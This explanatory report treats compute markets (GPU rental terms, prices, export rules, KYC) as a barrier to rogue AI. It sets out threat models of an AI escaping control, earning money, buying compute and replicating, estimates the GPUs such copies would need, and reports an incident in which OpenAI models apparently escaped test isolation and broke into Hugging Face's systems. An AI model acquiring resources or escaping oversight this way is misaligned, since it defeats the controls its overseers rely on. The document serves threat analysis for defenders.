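# Turning Money into Compute: Cloud, GPU Rental and Chip Markets as a Limit on Rogue AI

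## What does it mean to turn money into compute, and for whom is it hard?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and most organisations that need it rent time on those chips. A buyer with enough money may still be unable to rent them. The provider may have no capacity left, may be keeping what it has for larger customers, or may be legally barred from serving that buyer. It can also stop serving a customer it has already accepted.

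Researchers who study loss of control over AI often describe a system that earns or steals money, pays for computing power and copies itself onto it. If compute is easy to buy, the only way to stop such a system at this stage is to keep it from getting money. If buying it is slow, or requires proof of identity, the companies that sell compute act as a safeguard, whether or not they intend to.

In early 2026, buyers with money often could not get compute, even when nobody objected to them. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a search for 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small order by industry standards, in which half the providers the firm asked had sold out completely. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Providers could choose their customers, ask for larger prepayments and set the start date.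 SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it sees the market closely but also has an interest in talk of scarcity. Other reporting agrees, however. Digital Today, relaying The Information, reported that clouds were limiting capacity for smaller customers, and that the shortage had reached startups with money from Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. According to The Decoder, relaying the Wall Street Journal, the AI cloud company CoreWeave now makes smaller customers sign for three years instead of one. For a contract that long, cash is not enough, because the seller wants a customer it can still find, and if necessary sue, in the third year.

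Other buyers face a legal barrier, however much they can pay. On 19 November 2026, a new rule took effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

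### Chips, hours and operations

An accelerator is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Accelerators are commonly called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because the leading ones descend from chips that drew computer graphics. Nvidia makes most of them. Providers price rentals by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Renting 100 GPUs for a day and renting 2,400 GPUs for an hour both come to 2,400 GPU-hours, but the second order is far harder to fill.

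A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. A chip can do more operations per second when it stores each number less precisely. For the faster version of the H100, NVIDIA (2024) lists a peak of 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips calculations that involve zeros. Without it, the peak is 2,000 trillion, so one GPU-hour provides at most 2 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸, operations. With 16-bit numbers, the maximum is half that, 3.6 × 10¹⁸. Real work falls short of these peaks because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

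Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that the unit does not perfectly reflect how chips compare in real use. It also leaves out location, so a thousand H100s count the same whether they are in one hall or in a thousand separate buildings.

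Training a large model and running it normally require different kinds of compute. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A large training run spreads one calculation over many GPUs that must constantly exchange results, so it normally needs a connected cluster: many GPUs in one place, with links fast enough for them to work on a single run. Inference is running the finished model. Each copy needs enough memory to hold the weights (an H100 has 80 gigabytes), but separate copies need no fast link between them and can run in different cities. An AI system needs only inference to keep operating, but to build a stronger successor it would probably need training too, which requires a much scarcer kind of compute.

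### Five routes

Even leading AI companies commonly rent their compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own "virtually all" of the compute the two companies use. A buyer without such partners has five main ways to get compute, which differ in who holds the chips and who deals with the customer.

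| Route | Who owns the chips | Who can switch them off | Who sees the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Mostly the cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, through the account, billing and usage records |
| Neocloud | The neocloud, often with lenders or lessors behind it | The neocloud, and the data-centre operator if the neocloud rents its space | The neocloud, through a contract or an account |
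| GPU marketplace | Many separate hosts | Each host for its own machines; the site for the account | The site holds the account and takes payment; the host sees a job on its machine |
| Token-paid network | Many separate hosts | Each host, for its own machines | The host sees a job and a payment address; a company that runs the network's website may know more |
| Owned hardware in colocation | The buyer | The buyer, and the data-centre operator, who controls power and access | The chip seller at the time of sale; the data-centre operator for as long as the hardware stays |

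A hyperscaler is one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much less than that is open to outside customers. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Hyperscalers also set quotas that limit how many GPUs an account may use.

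These companies can learn a lot about a customer without reading the customer's files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing information and basic technical data on hardware use are probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to add up the compute it uses. Providers can't see finer details, such as what data a customer trains on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers act as enforcers, for example by disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider can do this because it runs the machines, but it first needs a reason to suspect that customer.

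A neocloud is a smaller cloud company, such as CoreWeave or Lambda, whose main business is renting GPUs. The neocloud on the contract may be only one of several parties with a claim on the chips. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes operators that borrow against the rents their customers have promised, manufacturers that guarantee part of those rents, and sites where different borrowers finance different parts. Lenders want predictable income, so these deals favour long commitments, often on take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. A buyer without a credit record fits badly into that kind of financing, even if it has plenty of cash.

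Resale puts more companies between the chips and the person using them, and the owner may know only its immediate tenant. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers sometimes sign for a neocloud's capacity and sell it on to an AI laboratory, and that it has heard of tenants who divide up their clusters and sublet them. The November rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and that information tends to get lost as capacity is resold.

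A GPU marketplace is a site that lists machines belonging to many hosts and takes payment for renting them. A customer removed by one host can rent from another, but the site can close the customer's account altogether. A token-paid network does a similar job through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, and pays its hosts in cryptocurrency. Control over accounts is divided there, or weaker than on a marketplace site. In colocation, the buyer owns the chips and pays a data centre for space, power and cooling. This avoids the cloud companies, but the buyer has to get the chips first and then depends on a data centre operator who knows where they are.

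### Who looks for compute outside the ordinary channels

Three kinds of actor have reason to avoid buying compute through ordinary channels. States and companies under export controls want advanced chips, or remote access to them, that the law denies them. Criminal groups have money they cannot easily explain. The third is a rogue AI, an AI system that runs and acquires resources without the authorisation of the people responsible for it.

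Researchers imagine several forms of rogue AI, some of which involve people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "autonomous replication" for an AI's ability to make money, acquire computing resources, install copies of itself and adapt when someone tries to stop it, all without human help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a single person could release a capable AI agent with no safeguards, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that pays individuals or companies to carry out tasks for it. Someone who rents GPUs for an AI might or might not know whom they were working for.

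The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The subject here is buying compute rather than stealing it, and different people can prevent each. A thief uses compute without the owner's consent, for instance through a hijacked account, and the defence is mainly computer security. A buyer pays a provider that has agreed to serve it, so the defence depends on what the provider asks before agreeing and what it notices afterwards. Renting GPUs with money stolen elsewhere still counts as buying, because the provider made a sale.

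Some of the literature skips the step of buying compute. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats acquiring cryptocurrency as "virtually indistinguishable" from the ability to acquire resources, because people can swap it so easily for goods and services. That may hold for many goods, but the startups that clouds were rationing in early 2026 had plenty of money and were still short of GPUs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably, which also assumes that replacement servers are available.

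Most of the evidence on how purchases go comes from states, companies and criminals, because they have been trying to buy compute for years. Prosecutors bring cases against them, and export agencies write rules in response to what they find. The record is lopsided because it covers mostly people who got caught, but it concerns real sellers and real checks. Direct evidence on AI buyers comes mainly from tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, from a set that includes buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks of financial services. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at copying themselves onto machines and keeping their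 access. AISI still thought real-world success unlikely, but that judgement was about models that are now more than a year old. The simplified purchases also leave out obstacles such as sold-out providers and three-year contracts.

North Korea is the human case usually compared with rogue AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the country has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a rogue AI could use the same methods and keep copies of itself running in scattered data centres. The comparison is reasonable for getting money but works less well for getting and running compute, because a sanctioned state has territory where it can run chips that no foreign company can switch off, and officials and front companies that can sign leases and attend meetings.

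An AI has no legal identity. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, treats such a system as property and suggests that, if nobody can trace its creator, ownership should go to whoever first gains access and takes custody. On that view, the AI could never be a provider's customer, only something a customer might own. This is hard to reconcile with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify who its customers are before serving them. These checks often look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. A rogue AI may have no such person behind it, or only a hired one who controls nothing.

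Unlike a state or a gang, the AI can work at many sites at once without recruiting or moving staff. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that it can run as many copies of itself as its computing resources allow. A state that wants to train a frontier model has to assemble one large cluster, which is hard to overlook. An AI that only wants to survive could use small amounts of compute in different places, and no single provider would see all of it. How much that helps the AI depends on how few GPUs each copy needs.

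## How much compute does it take to run an AI system, and how much to train one?

A trained model can run on two to a few dozen GPUs, depending mostly on its size, and the same GPUs can serve many agents at once. Training a frontier model from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of GPUs for about three months.

### Running a model

Memory sets the minimum, because the GPUs together must hold all of the weights:

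memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Developers have usually stored each one in 16 bits, or two bytes. Storing them in 8 or 4 bits cuts the memory to a half or a quarter, but loses some accuracy unless the developer has trained the model to tolerate it. Dividing the total memory a model needs by the memory of one GPU gives the number of GPUs needed to run one copy.

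Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test case. It ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which covers models whose weights anyone can download. When the model first appeared in October 2026, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). No earlier open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

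The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any moment. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same two figures, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains the design: the model contains 896 specialised blocks and uses 16 of them for each piece of text. The rest must stay in memory anyway, because the next piece may call for different ones. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in 4 bits, or half a byte. If K3.1 Pro does the same, the sum is:

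2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

At 4 bits per weight, K3's weights alone fill 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is a minimum, because Moonshot keeps some parts of K3 at higher precision. At 8 bits, the weights would fill 35.

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to hold a model. Openzeka (2026), a distributor of Nvidia hardware, ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight B300 GPUs, a newer Nvidia chip. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more accelerators working as one system. A company serving many customers would want the larger system because it uses each chip more efficiently.

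Eighteen H100s may be enough on paper but still work badly. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, "struggles" with Kimi K3 on agent tasks. SemiAnalysis attributes this partly to the model's size, but mainly to nobody having written the low-level software the model needs on those chips. Programming is one of the few inputs a capable rogue AI might have plenty of, so the missing software could be a smaller obstacle for it than for an ordinary customer.

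A running model needs working memory in addition to the memory that holds its weights. While it handles a request, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far in what engineers call the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of requests. Storing the weights at lower precision leaves more room for this cache. vLLM (2026), the open-source project behind a widely used program for running models, fit the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 onto two GPUs at 4 bits, compared with four at 8 bits. Requests that often filled the whole cache at 8 bits took up only about a quarter of it at 4 bits.

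### From GPUs to agents

One copy of the weights can serve many agents, because the GPUs work on many requests side by side. Providers measure output in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, and have nothing to do with the cryptocurrency tokens that some networks pay to hosts. The number of agents is then:

agents served = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent

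Openzeka's server produced about 1,760 to 1,860 tokens a second when it ran 64 requests at once, or 27 to 29 for each request. Its eight B300 GPUs therefore kept 64 agents, eight per GPU, writing much faster than people read. With one request at a time, it produced about 100 tokens a second, so most of its capacity went unused.

However, that test makes the hardware look better than it would when running an agent. Openzeka fixed every prompt at about 128 tokens and every answer at 128, whereas an agent that writes software or runs a business keeps taking in files, web pages and its own earlier work. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* uses an agent coding test with around 200,000 tokens of context per session.

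For such work, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per GPU, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. The larger figure is for total tokens, which appear to include the text going into the model as well as the text coming out, so dividing it by 50 to get 122 agents per GPU would probably give too high a number. If an agent takes in 50 tokens for every one it writes, then at 50 written tokens a second it uses 2,550 tokens a second in all, and one GPU serves about 2.4 such agents. If it takes in ten for every one, the GPU serves about 11. The ratio is an assumption, and it affects the result more than most of the hardware figures do. Agents also spend time waiting for a program to finish or a page to load, so the same GPUs can support more agents than are active at any one moment.

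A GPU produces fewer tokens in total when it runs each agent faster, so an operator who wanted as many copies as possible would run them slowly. On the B300, SemiAnalysis measured 7,855 tokens a second per GPU when each user received 30 tokens a second, but only 2,027 when each received 200. Openzeka found a similar trade-off with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. It raised the speed for a lone user from 101 to 188 tokens a second, but with 64 users it cut each one's speed from 27 to 11.

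### How far the answer moves

Peak speed can greatly understate how much two chips differ when they run a large model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* compared the H200 with Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 GPUs in one rack. Each GB300 chip delivered 43 times as many tokens as an H200 at one operating speed and 112 times as many at another. The GB300 chip's peak speed is only a few times that of an H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100.

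This complicates estimates in H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which supplied the compute figures for the *AI 2027* scenario, converts chips by processing performance and calls this a strong proxy for inference as well as training. The measurements suggest otherwise for a model the size of Kimi K3, though part of the gap comes from the missing Hopper software and would shrink if someone wrote it. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as processing performance, according to its *Our latest work*.

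Software alone can change a GPU's output several-fold. NVIDIA ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on 24 GPUs and added improvements to the serving software one by one. Together, they roughly tripled the number of tokens each GPU handled.

The compute needed to run a model depends most on its size. Artificial Analysis gives Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, a score of 318 on its Progress Index. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also from Alibaba, scores 320 with 180 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model needs 1.2 terabytes of memory, or 15 H100s, and the smaller one needs 90 gigabytes, which fits on two. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than both, at 341. The index can miss abilities that a rogue AI would need, such as staying on task for weeks, but these scores suggest that a buyer loses fairly little capability by choosing a model that needs only two GPUs.

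The compute needed for a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and lower seller margins rather than from using less compute. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar is improving by only about 1.5 times a year. Even at the slow end of the range, smaller models, better software and thinner margins therefore account for a sixfold yearly fall. Limits on compute thus weaken each year against a system of fixed ability, though they may hold against the newest and largest models.

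### Copies on a given stock of chips

Published estimates of the size of a rogue AI population vary with their assumptions about growth. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the *AI 2027* scenario by a different writer, describes a hypothetical future with about 100,000 rogue instances in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. In this scenario, a developer releases the weights of a capable model in mid-2026, and people deploy copies with starting funds and instructions to earn money. Most of the income is spent on more compute. Governments respond too late and cannot remove all the copies without closing most data centres. A commenter on the scenario estimates a ceiling of a few million instances, because a model of roughly human level would be too large to run in greater numbers.

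At Kimi K3's throughput of eight agents per B300, 100,000 agents would need 12,500 GPUs. With long inputs, each GPU can run only 2.4 agents, so the same population would need about 42,000. A million agents would need between 125,000 and 420,000 GPUs, as many as a large AI company uses to train a model. A smaller model would need far fewer. The scenario's growth is therefore much easier to believe for a model like Qwen3.8-Flash-Next than for one like Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless rogue AIs could rent a sizeable share of the world's newest chips.

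METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set a threshold at which a rogue AI population becomes dangerous. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its work, the threshold is more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and METR's researchers disagreed about how likely minimally capable agents were to reach it. By the memory formula, 10,000 H100s could hold the weights of about 550 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro or 5,000 copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and each copy could serve several agents. The same number of B300s could run between 24,000 and 80,000 Kimi agents.

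### Training a model from scratch

For training, the quantity that matters is the total FLOP, and the formula is:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Chip speed is the peak rate, 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation, on H100s that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers:

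10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 694 million GPU-hours

Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the run needs about 320,000 H100s for the whole period. They must all be in one cluster, or in a few clusters joined by very fast links.

The largest training run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size takes 347 million GPU-hours, or about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Models newer than Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, have probably used more, but few developers publish the figure. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of growth at that pace would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 1.7 billion GPU-hours, or about 800,000 H100s for 90 days. That would use more than half of the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which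 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

A utilisation of 40% may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training. They studied Chinese companies that use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that utilisation, the Grok 4 run would take between 400 and 940 million GPU-hours. Training with 8-bit numbers would reduce the GPU-hours needed, since the chip's peak speed is higher, but only one model in their sample used it.

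A buyer short of chips could train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But with 10,000 H100s, the threshold at which a rogue population would worry METR, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years, and with 1,000 it would take forty. By then the model would be far out of date. A rogue population could therefore reach METR's threshold and still be unable to train a frontier model from scratch.

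The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Denain and Wu found that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the same shares held for a run of Grok 4's size, the whole programme would take between 1.5 and 3.6 billion GPU-hours. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run used less.

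Someone copying the leaders might be able to skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to learn from. Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so we can't tell from it how much a latecomer saves.

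### Improving a model that already exists

A rogue AI could train its own weights or a published model further instead of starting from scratch. The cheapest way is to fine-tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes an adapter called BTL-3, which adapts a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to coding and tool use, and reports very strong benchmark results.

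As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 25% utilisation that is 180 GPU-hours, or just under a day on one server with eight H100s. Training an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same amount of text would take about 700 GPU-hours. Memory again sets the number of chips, because the model needs 5.6 terabytes when stored in 16 bits. That requires at least 70 H100s, which would finish the arithmetic in about ten hours.

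Reinforcement learning needs much more compute. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights towards what worked. Most of the compute is used to generate the attempts. This is inference, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their method section, but 1% to 10% in the appendix on their simulation. Across the full range from 1% to 20%, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total, would take between 1.4 and 28 million GPU-hours, or 640 to 13,000 H100s for 90 days. Because much of the work is inference, the chips generating attempts would not all have to be in one cluster.

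MiniMax and Z.ai, which are just below the frontier, show how much compute a full research programme takes. Dividing their reported spending by the hourly prices that Denain and Wu assume gives 47 to 94 million GPU-hours over a year for MiniMax and 72 to 144 million for Z.ai. That is equivalent to running 5,400 to 10,700 GPUs around the clock for MiniMax and 8,200 to 16,400 for Z.ai, not counting hardware that Z.ai owned. A rogue population at METR's threshold could roughly match MiniMax's compute, but only if it stopped using its chips to run itself.

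Similarly, the AIs in the rogue replication scenario can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and by writing better software around the model, and they stay well behind the leading companies. Based on compute alone, the arithmetic supports this, but it does not rule out a research idea that greatly reduces the compute needed for training.

### GPU needs by purpose

The B300 figures come from measured throughput on Kimi K3, and the H100 figures come from the two formulas. The agent counts assume that the GPUs are always busy.

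| Purpose | GPUs | For how long | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one copy of a 180-billion-parameter model | 2 H100s | As long as it runs | 4-bit weights |
| Hold one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 B300s, or at least 18 H100s | As long as it runs | 4-bit weights; software for H100s still poor |
| Run 64 Kimi agents | 8 to 27 B300s | As long as they run | Short prompts at the low end; 50 tokens in for each one out at the high end |
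| Run 100,000 Kimi agents | 12,500 to 42,000 B300s | As long as they run | Same |
| Run 1 million Kimi agents | 125,000 to 420,000 B300s | As long as they run | Same |
| Fine-tune an adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model | 8 H100s | Just under a day | 1 billion tokens; 25% utilisation |
| Fine-tune an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro | At least 70 H100s | About 10 hours | Same, with 16-bit weights |
| Reinforcement learning, 10²⁴ FLOP | 640 to 13,000 H100s | 90 days | 1% to 20% utilisation |
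| Research programme of a company such as MiniMax or Z.ai | 5,400 to 16,400, mostly H800-class | A year | Reported spending and assumed rental prices |
| Final training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 H100s | 90 days | 40% utilisation |
| Final training run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 H100s | 90 days | 40% utilisation |
| Final training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 800,000 H100s | 90 days | 40% utilisation; one year's growth beyond Grok 4 |
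| Whole research programme behind a run the size of Grok 4's | 175,000 to 410,000 H100s | A year | Final run takes 10% to 23% of the total |

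## What does an hour on a GPU cost, and what terms come with it?

In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 at neoclouds, based on completed rentals (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, cost three to four times as much, and hyperscalers charge far more than neoclouds for the same chip. A buyer who commits for a year or more usually pays less per hour, but must pay part of the bill in advance and persuade the seller that they will pay the rest.

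### Ways of paying

A customer who rents on demand pays for the time used and can stop at any point. *Agora* (2025) surveyed six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found that several providers already charge by the second, mainly for the self-service products of both kinds of company. The seller risks little more than a small unpaid bill, so the buyer's credit history hardly matters. The buyer still has to pass the provider's identity checks and find a free GPU. Finding one can be harder than passing the checks because, as SemiAnalysis explains, providers rarely change their on-demand prices. In a shortage, the GPUs run out while the listed price stays the same.

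Spot rentals, also called interruptible rentals, use capacity that the provider would otherwise leave idle, and the provider can take the GPUs back. The discount is usually large. *Spotlight* (2026) found that H100s at Amazon, Google and Microsoft averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 on spot in June 2026. But the discount can disappear. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw customers pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon. A buyer with cash and no credit history can use spot as easily as on-demand capacity, but has to plan for interruptions. When the provider reclaims a machine, an operator running many separate copies of a model loses one copy, while a training run spread over many machines has to stop and resume from its last saved state.

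Most rental business happens under contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. Neoclouds prefer terms of at least a year. Contracts are commonly take-or-pay, and buyers typically pay 25% in advance on terms of a year or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On a one-year contract, that deposit covers three months' rent. The seller relies on the customer's promise to pay for the other nine, so a missing credit history matters. A buyer with plenty of cash could offer a larger deposit or pay for the whole term upfront, but it would then take on the credit risk, because it would be owed months of service by a company that may itself be deep in debt.

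Contracts of four or five years are mostly for AI laboratories. One contract can cover 50 or 100 megawatts of data-centre power, which SemiAnalysis estimates is enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 racks. Because the neocloud borrows against the contract, lenders look at the customer's credit rating, and a hyperscaler with a better rating sometimes signs in the laboratory's place. Prepayments above 20% used to be unusual on these contracts, but laboratories had started agreeing to them by early 2026. A buyer with no credit rating would have to fund the hardware itself.

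The largest customers can also get terms that smaller ones cannot. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but after early 2027 the agreement can end on 90 days' notice, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). CoreWeave's smaller customers have to sign for three years.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis publishes the longest of these price histories for the H100. Its composite index combines listed prices from many kinds of seller with survey data. The ranges for on-demand rentals and one-year contracts cover only the middle half of prices.

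| Period | Composite index, $ per GPU-hour | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
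| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

During the 2023 shortage, the composite price was more than twice the one-year contract price. Both prices then fell for two years. Providers cut prices to keep their spare GPUs rented, and most people in the market expected the H100 to get much cheaper once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

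Instead, the one-year price rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35, based on the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, open-weight models and video generation, and to the price of memory chips. Server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. The composite index hardly moved in those months, so it did not reflect the shortage.

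Rents for older chips then levelled off. In August, the chief executive of Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indices, said H100 and A100 rents had risen about 20% since January but had barely changed in the previous 20 days, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Rents for Blackwell chips kept climbing. Ornn, which publishes a rival index, recorded a 48% rise for the B200, a Blackwell chip, after late August, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

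In Ornn's data, prices fell first for the newest chip, the B300. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives Ornn's prices for Monday 23 November. The B300 was at $10.87, down 24% from mid-October, which implies a peak of about $14.30. The H200 was at $6.53, down 16% from 11 November, and the B200 was at $9.07, down 8.8% from 8 November.

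On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of a broader cooling in the rental market. Its first example was SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, Google and others. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers pay. According to the same note, Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time.

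Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that its customers are leaving. 凤凰网, citing the technology site Wccftech, reports that Musk said Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity. Earlier in November, however, Anthropic executives had told financial analysts that the agreement would not run past the middle of 2027. Both could be true if Anthropic gives up old chips and takes new ones, but Musk also has capacity to sell, which gives him a reason to emphasize demand. SpaceX cut its price because it has more reason than most providers to fill its older machines quickly. It rents mostly on short leases and expects a large delivery of Nvidia's next generation in 2027.

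The US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November may push rents down further. According to the SemiAnalysis note, as Parekh quotes it from The Information, the rule would redirect chips to the United States from Southeast Asian data centres that had served Chinese companies. If so, the rule would shut out one group of buyers but make compute cheaper and easier to find for everyone else.

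By 28 November, a few days later, some prices had partly recovered. The H200 had risen 14.7% in a week to $6.88 and the B200 4.7% to $9.52, while the B300 had fallen another 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 rose 2.1% to $2.95. For chips other than the B300, a month of falling prices is too short to call a trend, and B200 rents were still about 50% higher than in late August.

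### Why the indices disagree

Of the two hourly H100 prices for mid-October, $2.74 is an index of completed rentals at neoclouds that gives larger deals more weight, and $3.53 is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers. Customers who rent a lot can negotiate, and the median counts advertised rates even if nobody accepts them. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two prices directly, partly because they cover different days.

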